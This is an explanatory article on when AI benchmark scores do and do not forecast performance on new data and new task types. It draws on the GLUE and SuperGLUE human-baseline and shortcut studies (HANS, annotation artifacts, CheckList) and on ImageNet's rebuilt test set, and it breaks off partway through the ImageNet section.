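# When AI benchmark scores forecast performance on new kinds of task, and when they did not

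## What a benchmark score is used to forecast

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The items may be exam questions, photographs to label or faulty programs to repair. Developers publish scores when they release a new model (the trained program that produces the answers), and buyers, investors and officials use those scores to forecast how the model will do at other work. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because it needs that ability to file taxes or price insurance, and do not really care about its score on any particular mathematics test. A forecast based on a benchmark score can be too high or too low.

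Benchmarks began with a more modest purpose. In the 1960s, buyers chose between computers by running the same program on each, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). AI took up the practice in the late 1980s through DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. DARPA had funded work on translation and object recognition that researchers had promised within months or years, but it struggled to tell whether any of it was progressing. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency responded by setting narrow problems, publishing data for building systems, and grading every system on data withheld from its builders.

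### Scores and human baselines

The simplest score is an average. Each item gets a mark *s* of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score over *n* items is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, so 80 right answers out of 100 give 80%. In HellaSwag, a benchmark from 2019, the model reads a description and picks the most likely next event. In an example that one of HellaSwag's makers gave in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, someone is spinning a hula hoop, and the model has to recognize that they might plausibly hold the hoop in their hands next but not get out of a car.

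The effective range of a benchmark score is rarely 0 to 100%. Guessing on four-option questions earns 25% on average, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect solver below 100%, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will average 62.5%. Scores also vary by chance. On 100 items, a model whose true rate is 80% will usually score between 72% and 88%.

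Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them. The benchmarks were at fault in 63% of the error cases they audited, so the published scores had substantially understated what the models could do.

A human baseline is the score of a sample of people on the same benchmark, used as the mark for "human level". Google's chief executive relied on one when he announced that a version of the Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and called it the first model to outperform human experts there. A model described as above human level may have outscored only a few volunteers working in a hurry, so readers need to know who the people were, how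 long they had and what they could look up. Few benchmark papers give those details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine pictures and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should report the number of participants and any important difference between the conditions for people and for the model.

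### New data and new types of task

Work outside the benchmark can differ from it in two ways. One is distribution shift, in which the task type is the same but the data differ from the data used in training and testing. Suppose a bank trains a system to read the handwritten digits on American cheques, and it does well on a test set of other American cheques. The bank then opens a branch in France and uses the system there, where many people put a bar through the 7 and a long upstroke on the 1.

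Now suppose the bank asks the system to decide whether the signature on a cheque is forged. This is a different task type, because a task type is defined by what the system receives, what it must produce and how someone judges the result, and all three have changed. In everyday speech, a model that picks the right diagnosis from four options and one that writes a diagnosis without being given options are both "doing medicine", but they perform different task types because their outputs differ and must be judged differently.

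Readers can easily misinterpret a benchmark score because every benchmark has a name as well as a set of items. Raji and colleagues borrow a distinction from the linguist David Schlangen, who treats a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs. One can define that mapping with a description ("understand the text") or with a list of example pairs. Readers tend to take the score as a measure of performance on the described task, though it only measures performance on the listed examples.

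Statistics justifies only a limited forecast beyond the listed test items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for it: the test items did not influence how the model was built, they are independent random draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. When these conditions hold, a score estimates how the model will do on further items from that source. Forecasts about French cheques, which come from another source, or forged signatures, which are a different problem, need an extra assumption and separate evidence for it.

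### Level, ranking and trend

People draw three different forecasts from scores, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

A level forecast is the claim that a system will do about as well on the new task as its benchmark score suggests. A ranking forecast is the claim that whichever system has the higher benchmark score will also do better on the new task. Two invented models show how far these can come apart:

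| | Benchmark | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% |

The ranking forecast is right, although the level forecast is off by 30 points for both models. The correct ranking was enough for a firm that only had to choose between A and B, but a firm that took its staff off the work because it expected one error in ten now has four in ten. The ranking can also be wrong when both level forecasts are close, as when two models score 81% and 80% on the benchmark and then 79% and 82% at work.

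A ranking forecast should be checked on many models, because with only two a random guess gets the order right half the time. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic library records, is one such check. It ranked models on sorting texts by subject and compared the order with the order on two collections of natural text, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. An early comparison gave 0.877 with one collection and 0.777 with the other. On a later panel of 24 models, the two natural collections agreed more closely with each other, at 0.958. The ranking on synthetic records was therefore a decent guide to the ranking on natural text, whether or not the scores themselves matched.

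A trend forecast uses past growth in scores to predict when a given score will be reached. If the best score on a benchmark was 30% in one year, 45% in the next and 60% in the year after, a straight line predicts 90% two years later. Most trend forecasts that matter also include a level forecast, because people want to know what a system that scores 90% could do. Either forecast can be wrong even if the other is right. A scaling law, which is closely related, is a formula that links a language model's error in predicting text to the amount of computation, data and parameters (adjustable numbers) that go into it. Kearns attributes the surge of investment in AI during the 2020s largely to faith in the predictive power of these laws. Investors who act on that faith are implicitly making a forecast.

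### Which cases count

A case tests a benchmark forecast only if it has a score, a forecast that someone stated or acted on, and a measured outcome on different data or a different task. People often treat cases as proof even when one of these is missing. A model's poor result on a new test doesn't show that a forecast failed if nobody had expected the model to do well. A company's promises based on a score, and any doubts about them, are only opinion until someone measures the result.

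Vague forecasts also fail the rule. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tests, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The announcement cites a score and arguably makes a forecast, but no measurement could show that forecast to be right or wrong.

### Why an exam works better for people

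The habit of reading scores as forecasts comes from human exams, where it is somewhat justified. A bar exam does not test whether a candidate can calm a frightened client or notice that a client's story has changed. Examiners can leave these skills out because people who learn enough law to pass usually had them already or picked them up while learning it.

Psychologists have found for over a century that a person who does well on one mental task will probably do well on another, even in a different field. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which reviews the human findings before it turns to birds, reports that a single common factor accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores across a typical set of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that two different sets of varied tests rank people in much the same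 order.

Even so, general cognitive ability predicts people's job performance less well than many employers suppose. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the correlation at 0.22 in data from this century, compared with earlier estimates of 0.31 and 0.51. At 0.22, differences in ability account for about 5% of the variation in performance.

The bundle of skills that goes with a given score may be different for machines. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a human test is calibrated on a human population and that its scores may lose their meaning outside that population. For example, one would not give the SAT, a university entrance test, to small children. They require measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same amount of the underlying trait must have the same distribution of scores, whichever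 group they come from. Formally, F(X | ξ = y, g) must equal F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of scores, X is the test score, ξ is the trait and g is the test-taker's group. If this fails between people and language models, a model and a law graduate can both score 85% and differ widely in everything the exam did not test.

A model's training text may also contain the benchmark questions, a problem known as contamination, whereas examiners assume that candidates have never seen the exam questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a contaminated model to a student who received the question paper in advance.

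Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together across models. Kearns finds a dominant common factor in them, which seems to be largely a proxy for model size. This pattern can support a forecast of how models will rank against each other, so Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter go too far when they write, in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), that for AI an exam "measures only performance on the test itself". But the pattern doesn't justify expecting a model to have the skills that a person with the same score would usually have. It also doesn't always reflect ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that tests with a similar format sometimes agreed better than tests of the same named concept.

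### The case against "general" benchmarks, and the reply

Raji and colleagues object to the idea of a benchmark for general ability. Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. He finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and finally a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

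Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark is a finite collection its makers assembled from what was available, while "language understanding" or "visual understanding" has no such boundary. For the collection to represent the whole ability, its makers would need a theory of that ability and a systematic way to choose items from it, and the well-known general benchmarks have neither. The GLUE language benchmark, for instance, drew its tasks from an informal survey of colleagues. Adding more items would not fix this. They also argue that averages across such collections mislead, and quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who remarked that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but that anyone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want 99% or better. They still think benchmarks are useful for concrete tasks with a stated context.

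A benchmark used as a proxy only needs to predict performance on other tasks. It doesn't need to include those tasks. An optician's chart has no road signs on it, but it helps identify people who should not drive. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses test theory's distinction between content validity, which is whether a test covers the full scope of an ability, and criterion validity, which is whether its scores correlate with some outside result. Raji and colleagues show that general benchmarks lack content validity, but they do not show that these benchmarks lack criterion validity, which a benchmark can have in part. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude that scores on the image benchmark ImageNet are a poor guide to absolute performance elsewhere but a fairly good guide to how models rank, which is enough for tracking engineering progress.

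The reply, however, requires anyone who relies on prediction to name an outcome and measure it, and nobody can measure "general ability". Many benchmark makers have not done this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which slightly under half came with no reported validation, whether by argument or by data. A benchmark can also lose its predictive value if developers train towards it, because its scores may rise while the outcome they used to predict stays the same. Raji and colleagues are therefore right that a score cannot certify general ability, and whether it forecasts performance on a particular piece of work must be measured separately for each benchmark and outcome.

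### Failures draw more attention than successes

Known cases are a poor sample for estimating how often forecasts from benchmark scores fail. There is little to write about when a system works about as well as its score implied, while a celebrated model's failure on a simple sentence leads to a paper and often a headline. The share of failures among published cases will therefore overstate the true rate. Companies push the other way when they advertise their best scores, but an advertisement seldom includes a measured outcome.

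Researchers also keep citing the failures of old systems after newer ones have improved. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gives an example from 2017, when two researchers added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. The best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 on the ordinary test and 69 on the altered one, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers that analysed the weaknesses of language models, and found that the median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years.

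Some test sets are deliberately built from questions that models have failed. Bowman notes that if a model makes any mistakes at all, one can build a test on which it scores zero by collecting only those mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) disclose a milder form of this selection in *Humanity's First Exam*. They began with widely shared social-media posts about elementary errors, then wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries and whose failure had "shock value". Even on these questions, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. That drop would matter to anyone automating a routine job, but questions chosen for shock value cannot give the error rate in that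 job.

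## GLUE and SuperGLUE: scores above the human baseline and failures on simple sentences

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine tests of written English that appeared in April 2018. SuperGLUE, its harder successor, followed in 2019. Models overtook the human baseline on each within two years of its release. Over the same period, researchers found that models with high scores on these and similar tests failed on sentences most people find easy, such as ones about who paid whom.

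### The tasks and the average

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled the GLUE benchmark from existing datasets. In two of its tasks, the system judges a single sentence, for example whether a line from a film review is positive. In three more, it judges how close two sentences are in meaning, for example whether two differently worded questions on the website Quora are the same question. The other four tasks concern inference. In the largest of these, MultiNLI, the system reads one sentence (the premise) and decides whether a second (the hypothesis) must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction), or might be either (neutral).

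Developers usually train a model on a large amount of ordinary text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on each task's own examples. The GLUE score is the mean of nine task scores. Where a task has two measures, its score is their average. Every task counts equally, so 146 pronoun puzzles carry as much weight as 391,000 pairs of Quora questions.

SuperGLUE has eight tasks and, like GLUE, averages the scores across them. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, kept two of the hardest tasks from GLUE and chose the others from about 30 proposals. They dropped several candidates because BERT, a Google model from 2018, already did nearly as well as people on them, or better. SuperGLUE therefore began as a set of tasks that people did well and the models of 2019 did badly.

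### How people got their scores

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated the human baseline for GLUE at 87.1. They hired online crowdworkers and gave each one 20 practice examples for a task. They then had five workers answer each item in a sample of up to 500 test items per task, and scored the majority answer.

The models had far more training examples than the workers. On the Quora pairs, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures after training on 364,000 examples. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to no more than 500 examples per task, its overall GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. They also compared scores on only the items where all five workers agreed, and there people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5. This selection favours people, but their scores rose most on tasks with vague definitions, which suggests that unclear instructions had held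 the workers back.

SuperGLUE's human baseline is 89.8. The figures for four tasks came from earlier papers. For the rest, the benchmark's makers hired crowdworkers, gave them up to 30 practice examples, and took the majority of five answers to each test item. They used only 100 test items for most of these tasks.

### From 70 to 90.3

According to Nangia and Bowman, the average GLUE score was 70.0 at launch and had reached 83.9 by May 2019. In early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, above the human baseline. On SuperGLUE, models again scored below people, with BERT at 69.0 and people at 89.8. They remained below the human score until 29 December 2020, when Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9. A week later a combination of several DeBERTa models had a score of 90.3. *On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) reports that the top score had reached 91.3 by June 2023.

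Stanford University's AI Index (2021) said that language processing "outruns its evaluation metrics". In *DeBERTa*, He, Liu and colleagues (2020) called their result a milestone toward general AI, but later in the same paragraph they wrote that the model was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence" of language understanding, because people can take on a new task with few or no examples.

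The task scores they published show how narrow the lead was. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their mean.

| SuperGLUE task | What the system does | People | DeBERTa (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answers a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Judges whether a speaker holds a statement to be true | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Picks the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 98.4 |
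| MultiRC | Marks each proposed answer about a paragraph true or false | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fills in a name missing from a statement about a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Decides whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 |

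People scored higher than DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's overall lead came from MultiRC, and without that task people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) also put people ahead, by 88.7 to 87.6, using a geometric mean, which penalises a very low score on any one task. But that reversal came from including two extra diagnostic sets in the average. On the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa still has the higher geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1.

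A natural level forecast from these scores was that a model near the human baseline on GLUE's sentence pairs would judge other plain English sentences about as well. Hardly anyone stated this explicitly, but the phrase "general language understanding" in the benchmark's name suggests it. Unlike the claim about general AI, this forecast is specific enough to test.

### Half of each question is enough

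A shortcut is a pattern in the test data that makes it possible to answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if most of the false statements in a true-or-false quiz contain the word "never", a pupil who notices this can pass without knowing the subject. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors and doesn't favour the intended method over an easier one. If the same people wrote the training and test questions, the pattern holds in both, and using it raises the model's score.

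Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found such patterns in MultiNLI and in an older dataset of the same kind, SNLI. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses for both. A worker saw a premise and had to invent one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the workers' sentences included:

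- at least three people are on the dock (true);
- the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family (possible);
- the woman is not taking money for her sticks (false).

People who write hundreds of these sentences fall into habits. To write a false sentence, they add "not", "nobody" or "never", or say that someone is sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write one that could be true, they add a motive, which makes the sentence longer. Many of SNLI's premises describe photographs of dogs, so "cat" became a sign of contradiction.

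Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not have determined whether one sentence followed from another. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time, but the classifier correctly labeled 67% of the SNLI examples and about 53% of the MultiNLI examples.

This shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the leading models used it. To investigate whether they did, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into items their hypothesis-only classifier had got right ("easy") and items it had got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Because 72.7% is far above chance on three-way questions, the model must have learned something besides the cue words. The easy items may also be easy for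 legitimate reasons. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" is a typical word in true hypotheses, and a premise about a dog does support a hypothesis about an animal.

### HANS: sentences that break the rule

A challenge set is a more direct test. Its makers guess which shortcut a model is using and write items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. A good challenge set also includes matching items on which the shortcut gives the right answer. A model that relies on the shortcut will do very well on the items where it works and very badly on the rest, while a model that is simply bad at the task will do poorly on both kinds.

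McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a set, called HANS, around three rules of thumb that a model might have picked up:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise implies any sentence made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor."
- **Subsequence:** the premise implies any unbroken run of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced."
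- **Constituent:** the premise implies any complete phrase or clause inside it. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept."

In one pair of test items, the sentence "The judge was paid by the actor" entails that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both sentences contain the same words, so a model that only checks for word overlap will answer "entailment" for both and get only one right.

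McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each rule, five in which it works and five in which it fails, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. BERT, the best of them, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, all four models were almost always right where the rules work, but in most cases they were right less than 10% of the time where the rules fail. Random guessing would score 50%. BERT got every item wrong when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge."

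People did much better than the models on HANS, with crowdworkers averaging 76% and three linguists averaging 97%. The crowdworkers' errors fell about equally on both kinds of item, so they probably weren't using the models' rules of thumb.

The failures came largely from the training data. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that fit the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentences in the style of HANS, about 8% more data, BERT did very well on HANS. Its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the benchmark barely distinguished a model that could tell who paid whom from one that could not. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT handled some of the missing types but failed on others.

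MultiNLI scores were somewhat better at predicting how the models would rank on HANS. BERT had the highest MultiNLI score of the four models and also did best on two of HANS's three rules. But SPINN, which works from a diagram of the sentence's grammar, did best on the third rule despite having the lowest MultiNLI score.

### Arguments and product reviews

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined a result that had surprised them on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which is not part of GLUE. In this task, the system reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two extra assumptions makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the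 wrong one is that they all do.

BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao suspected that it was relying on cue words, and measured how useful a cue is by its coverage and productivity. Coverage, ξ, is the share of items in which the word appears in only one of the two assumptions. Productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the assumption with the word is correct. For "not", ξ was 0.64 and π was 0.61 across the whole dataset. Choosing the assumption with "not" in those items and guessing on the rest would score ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2, or about 57%. On the test items alone, this strategy would score about 52%, so "not" cannot explain BERT's result by itself.

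Stronger evidence came from removing the claim and the reason. BERT still scored 71% with only the two assumptions. Adding back just the reason or just the claim raised the score slightly, and Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to cues in those parts.

Niven and Kao then built a version of the test in which cue words could not help. For every item, they added a copy with the opposite claim, which made the other assumption correct. Each cue word now pointed to the right answer as often as to the wrong one. BERT, still trained on the original items, fell to 53% at best and 50% on average. They concluded that it "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for the models they trained, which had only 1,210 training examples, but it does not show what BERT could have learned from better data.

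In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues took the same approach to commercial products and introduced a testing method called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes templates that generate many short sentences to test each one. Some tests have a fixed right answer. Others change a detail and check whether the answer stays the same, as it should when only a city's name changes, or shifts in the expected direction.

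One test used sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should not be labelled negative. Of three commercial services that label text as positive, negative or neutral, Google's got about 90% of the sentences wrong, and Microsoft's and Amazon's got all of them wrong. Among research models trained on GLUE's film-review task, BERT failed on about 85% of the sentences and RoBERTa, a later model, on about 7%. RoBERTa had also scored higher on the benchmark, but only by a few points, which gave no indication of how large the difference on this test would be.

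Challenge sets can show that a model lacks a particular ability, but their failure rates do not measure how often it will err in ordinary use. They contain a much higher proportion of difficult sentences, such as reviews ending in "but it wasn't", than real customers write. A buyer therefore has to find out how often the model would need the missing ability in practice. The same kind of failure occurs outside language, for instance in systems that read medical images.

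### What "superhuman" was compared with

By 2023 the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's public leaderboard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the human scores were produced and found that people and models had mostly not been tested on the same questions. On BoolQ, people answered 100 questions, while models answered 3,245. The human score of 89% therefore has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so DeBERTa's lead of 1.4 points on that task is weak evidence that it outperforms people.

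Test conditions for people also varied by task. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks nobody had reported it. Most human scores came from a majority vote, which tends to cancel out individual mistakes, but the WiC score was an average of individual results.

Some of the answer keys were wrong. One BoolQ item pairs a passage about how many substitutes a football team may use with a question about whether a player can be substituted twice, and the answer is marked "yes". In a MultiRC item about what affects a change in motion, "Mass of the object" is marked true and "The object's mass" is marked false. MultiRC is the task that gave DeBERTa its overall lead, and one of its two measures gives credit for a question only if every proposed answer is marked correctly. A careful reader can therefore lose credit for a whole question because of one error in the key. A model trained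 on thousands of similar items may learn patterns in the key that have nothing to do with the passage.

Declerck and colleagues also gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. Most participants disagreed with the official answer on three of the six. Six items are too few to estimate how common such cases are, but they help explain why people score only 80% on a test about the meaning of everyday words.

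"Superhuman" on SuperGLUE therefore meant scoring higher than briefly trained crowdworkers had scored, usually on a small sample and against an answer key with some errors. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that the models were better than people at these tasks. They also say there was no proper evidence that people were better, since nobody had compared the two under fair conditions.

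### Warnings from the makers, and later progress

The paper that introduced GLUE also presented a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 items on matters such as double negation. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, used to check the set for shortcuts, scored 33% and 36%, about the same as guessing. The paper warned that results on this set were not expected to reflect performance in real applications.

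By 2019, the best models had passed the human baseline on GLUE's average score, but models reached only 0.42 on the diagnostic set, where people scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. GLUE's makers published this gap in the SuperGLUE paper, so there was already public evidence against treating the average score as proof of human-level understanding.

Later models closed most of the gap. SuperGLUE uses a simplified version of the set, on which BERT scored 23 out of 100 and people about 77. By 2023 Google's PaLM had reached 72.9. Progress was even faster on the pronoun puzzles, which were designed to exclude statistical cues. In one of them, a ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of styrofoam, and the reader must work out that "it" is the table. In May 2019 no system on GLUE's leaderboard could beat always giving the most common answer. Within a few months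 the best had reached 90.4%, and by 2023 the top score on SuperGLUE's version was 98.6%. These results and the gains on the altered SQuAD passages that Bowman described show that many of the early failures were specific to particular models and training sets.

Vega v2, which had the highest average in the 2023 table, scored −0.4 on the diagnostic set. A crude baseline that averages word meanings got the same score in 2019. The most likely explanation is that Vega's developers never prepared it for the diagnostic set, which does not count towards the average.

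The arrival of ChatGPT exposed a different weakness in SuperGLUE as a forecast. The benchmark compared models after training on each task, so it could not measure how well they handled tasks for which they had no training examples, an ability He and colleagues had said DeBERTa lacked. Declerck and colleagues cite tests in which ChatGPT, without fine-tuning, scored 58.0 on COPA and 64.6 on WiC, far below the specialised models at the top of the table. Yet ChatGPT could draft a letter or explain a joke on request, while a model fine-tuned for COPA chooses between two options. A buyer who ranked systems by SuperGLUE would have chosen the wrong one for varied office work.

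Schlangen also points out that benchmarks of this kind use finished written text that a stranger could understand without further context. In conversation, people interrupt, ask what the other person meant and rely on what they both know. Scores on isolated passages therefore give little basis for forecasting how well a model will handle conversation.

Papers published well after 2018 still report the kind of cues that Gururangan and colleagues found. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowdworkers, a classifier can still guess many labels from the hypotheses alone. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody" and "never" were still the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI. A stronger model may not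 need these cues, but we cannot tell from a high score on such data whether it used them.

### Easy questions in late 2026

Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, resembles a challenge set. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on its 544 questions. The five best scored more than ten points lower when they had to answer a question correctly on every attempt than when they had only one attempt.

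If a model always failed the same few questions and always passed the others, its consistent score would equal its single-try score. The lower consistent score means that models often answer a question correctly once and then get it, or a near copy of it, wrong. BERT, by contrast, failed every time on HANS sentences in which subject and object changed places. A tester can find an error like BERT's with one well-chosen sentence, but finding occasional errors takes many tries.

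Errors also add up over several steps. If they occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get five steps in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can do on simple things.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with these errors than with questions in text. A firm that wants a model to read scanned forms should therefore test it on scans, even if the model makes almost no mistakes on the same forms as text.

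## ImageNet: from sorted web photographs to other images

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by what they show. From 2010 to 2017, research groups used part of it in a yearly contest to see whose program could best name the object in a photograph. In 2015 a program made fewer errors than a published estimate of the human error rate. Researchers have since tried programs trained on ImageNet on a rebuilt version of its test set, on photographs of household objects in odd positions, and on practical jobs such as identifying animals in wildlife camera images.

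### The task and the photographs

The contest had 1,000 categories, including acorns, acoustic guitars and 120 breeds of dog. Each photograph had one label, but one labelled "acoustic guitar" might also show a stage and a microphone. Programs could therefore give five answers for each photograph, and the official top-5 score counted them as correct if any of the five matched the label. The stricter top-1 score counts only the first answer. Programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and were then tested on 100,000 others whose labels the organisers kept hidden.

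*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers gathered and labelled the photographs. They took category names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and typed them into image search engines. For one breed of dog they searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they repeated searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Crowdworkers then read a definition of the category and marked the photographs that fitted it. Several workers voted on each photograph, and the makers required more votes for a difficult category such as Burmese cats than for cats in general. A later check of 1,500 test photographs found five wrong labels.

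The labels were therefore good, but the method favoured certain photographs. To be included, a picture had to be on the web, appear in search results for the category's name, and show an object that most workers recognised.

### One annotator's 5.1%

The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). For comparison, Russakovsky and colleagues measured how well people did. Untrained people found the task extremely hard because they did not know the 1,000 categories, so the estimate came from two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong, which became the human baseline. The other practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

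In February 2015 a Microsoft team combined six models and reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. This was the first published result below the human figure, although the textbook credits ResNet, a later model. The lead of 0.16 points was too small to mean much, because the annotator's error rate, measured on 1,500 photographs, has a margin of about 1.1 points either way. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, clearly below the annotator's.

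Russakovsky and colleagues found that the annotator and GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, also made different mistakes. About 37% of the annotator's errors were confusions between similar breeds or species, and another 24% occurred because the annotator didn't know that the right category existed. GoogLeNet often missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, which caused none of the annotator's errors. It also often misclassified photographs with colour filters. Because the mistakes differed, an equal error rate was a poor reason to expect equal performance on other photographs. The Microsoft team warned that its result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and noted that programs still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

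### The same test, built again

A modest level forecast is that a model will do about as well on new photographs gathered in the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this with a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had also used, and kept only those uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's. They gave crowdworkers nearly the same instructions and chose ten photographs for each category, 10,000 in all.

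Every model did worse. The table gives top-1 accuracy for eight of the models, with their ranks among all those tested. The original scores are on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers commonly use as a test set because the labels are public.

| Model | Original score (%) | New score (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
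| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

The original scores overestimated accuracy on the new images by 10 to 14 points, but they predicted the models' ranking almost exactly. The changes in rank among the top models mean little, because each new score has a margin of error of about one point. On the top-5 measure, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

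Years of tuning models on the same photographs are an unlikely explanation for the lower scores on the new ones. Newer models would have gained most from such tuning and should therefore have lost most on the new photographs, but Recht and colleagues found that they lost least. The new score was roughly 1.11 times the original score minus 20.2 points, so each additional point on the original test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. This result doesn't exclude tuning that raised every model's score by the same amount.

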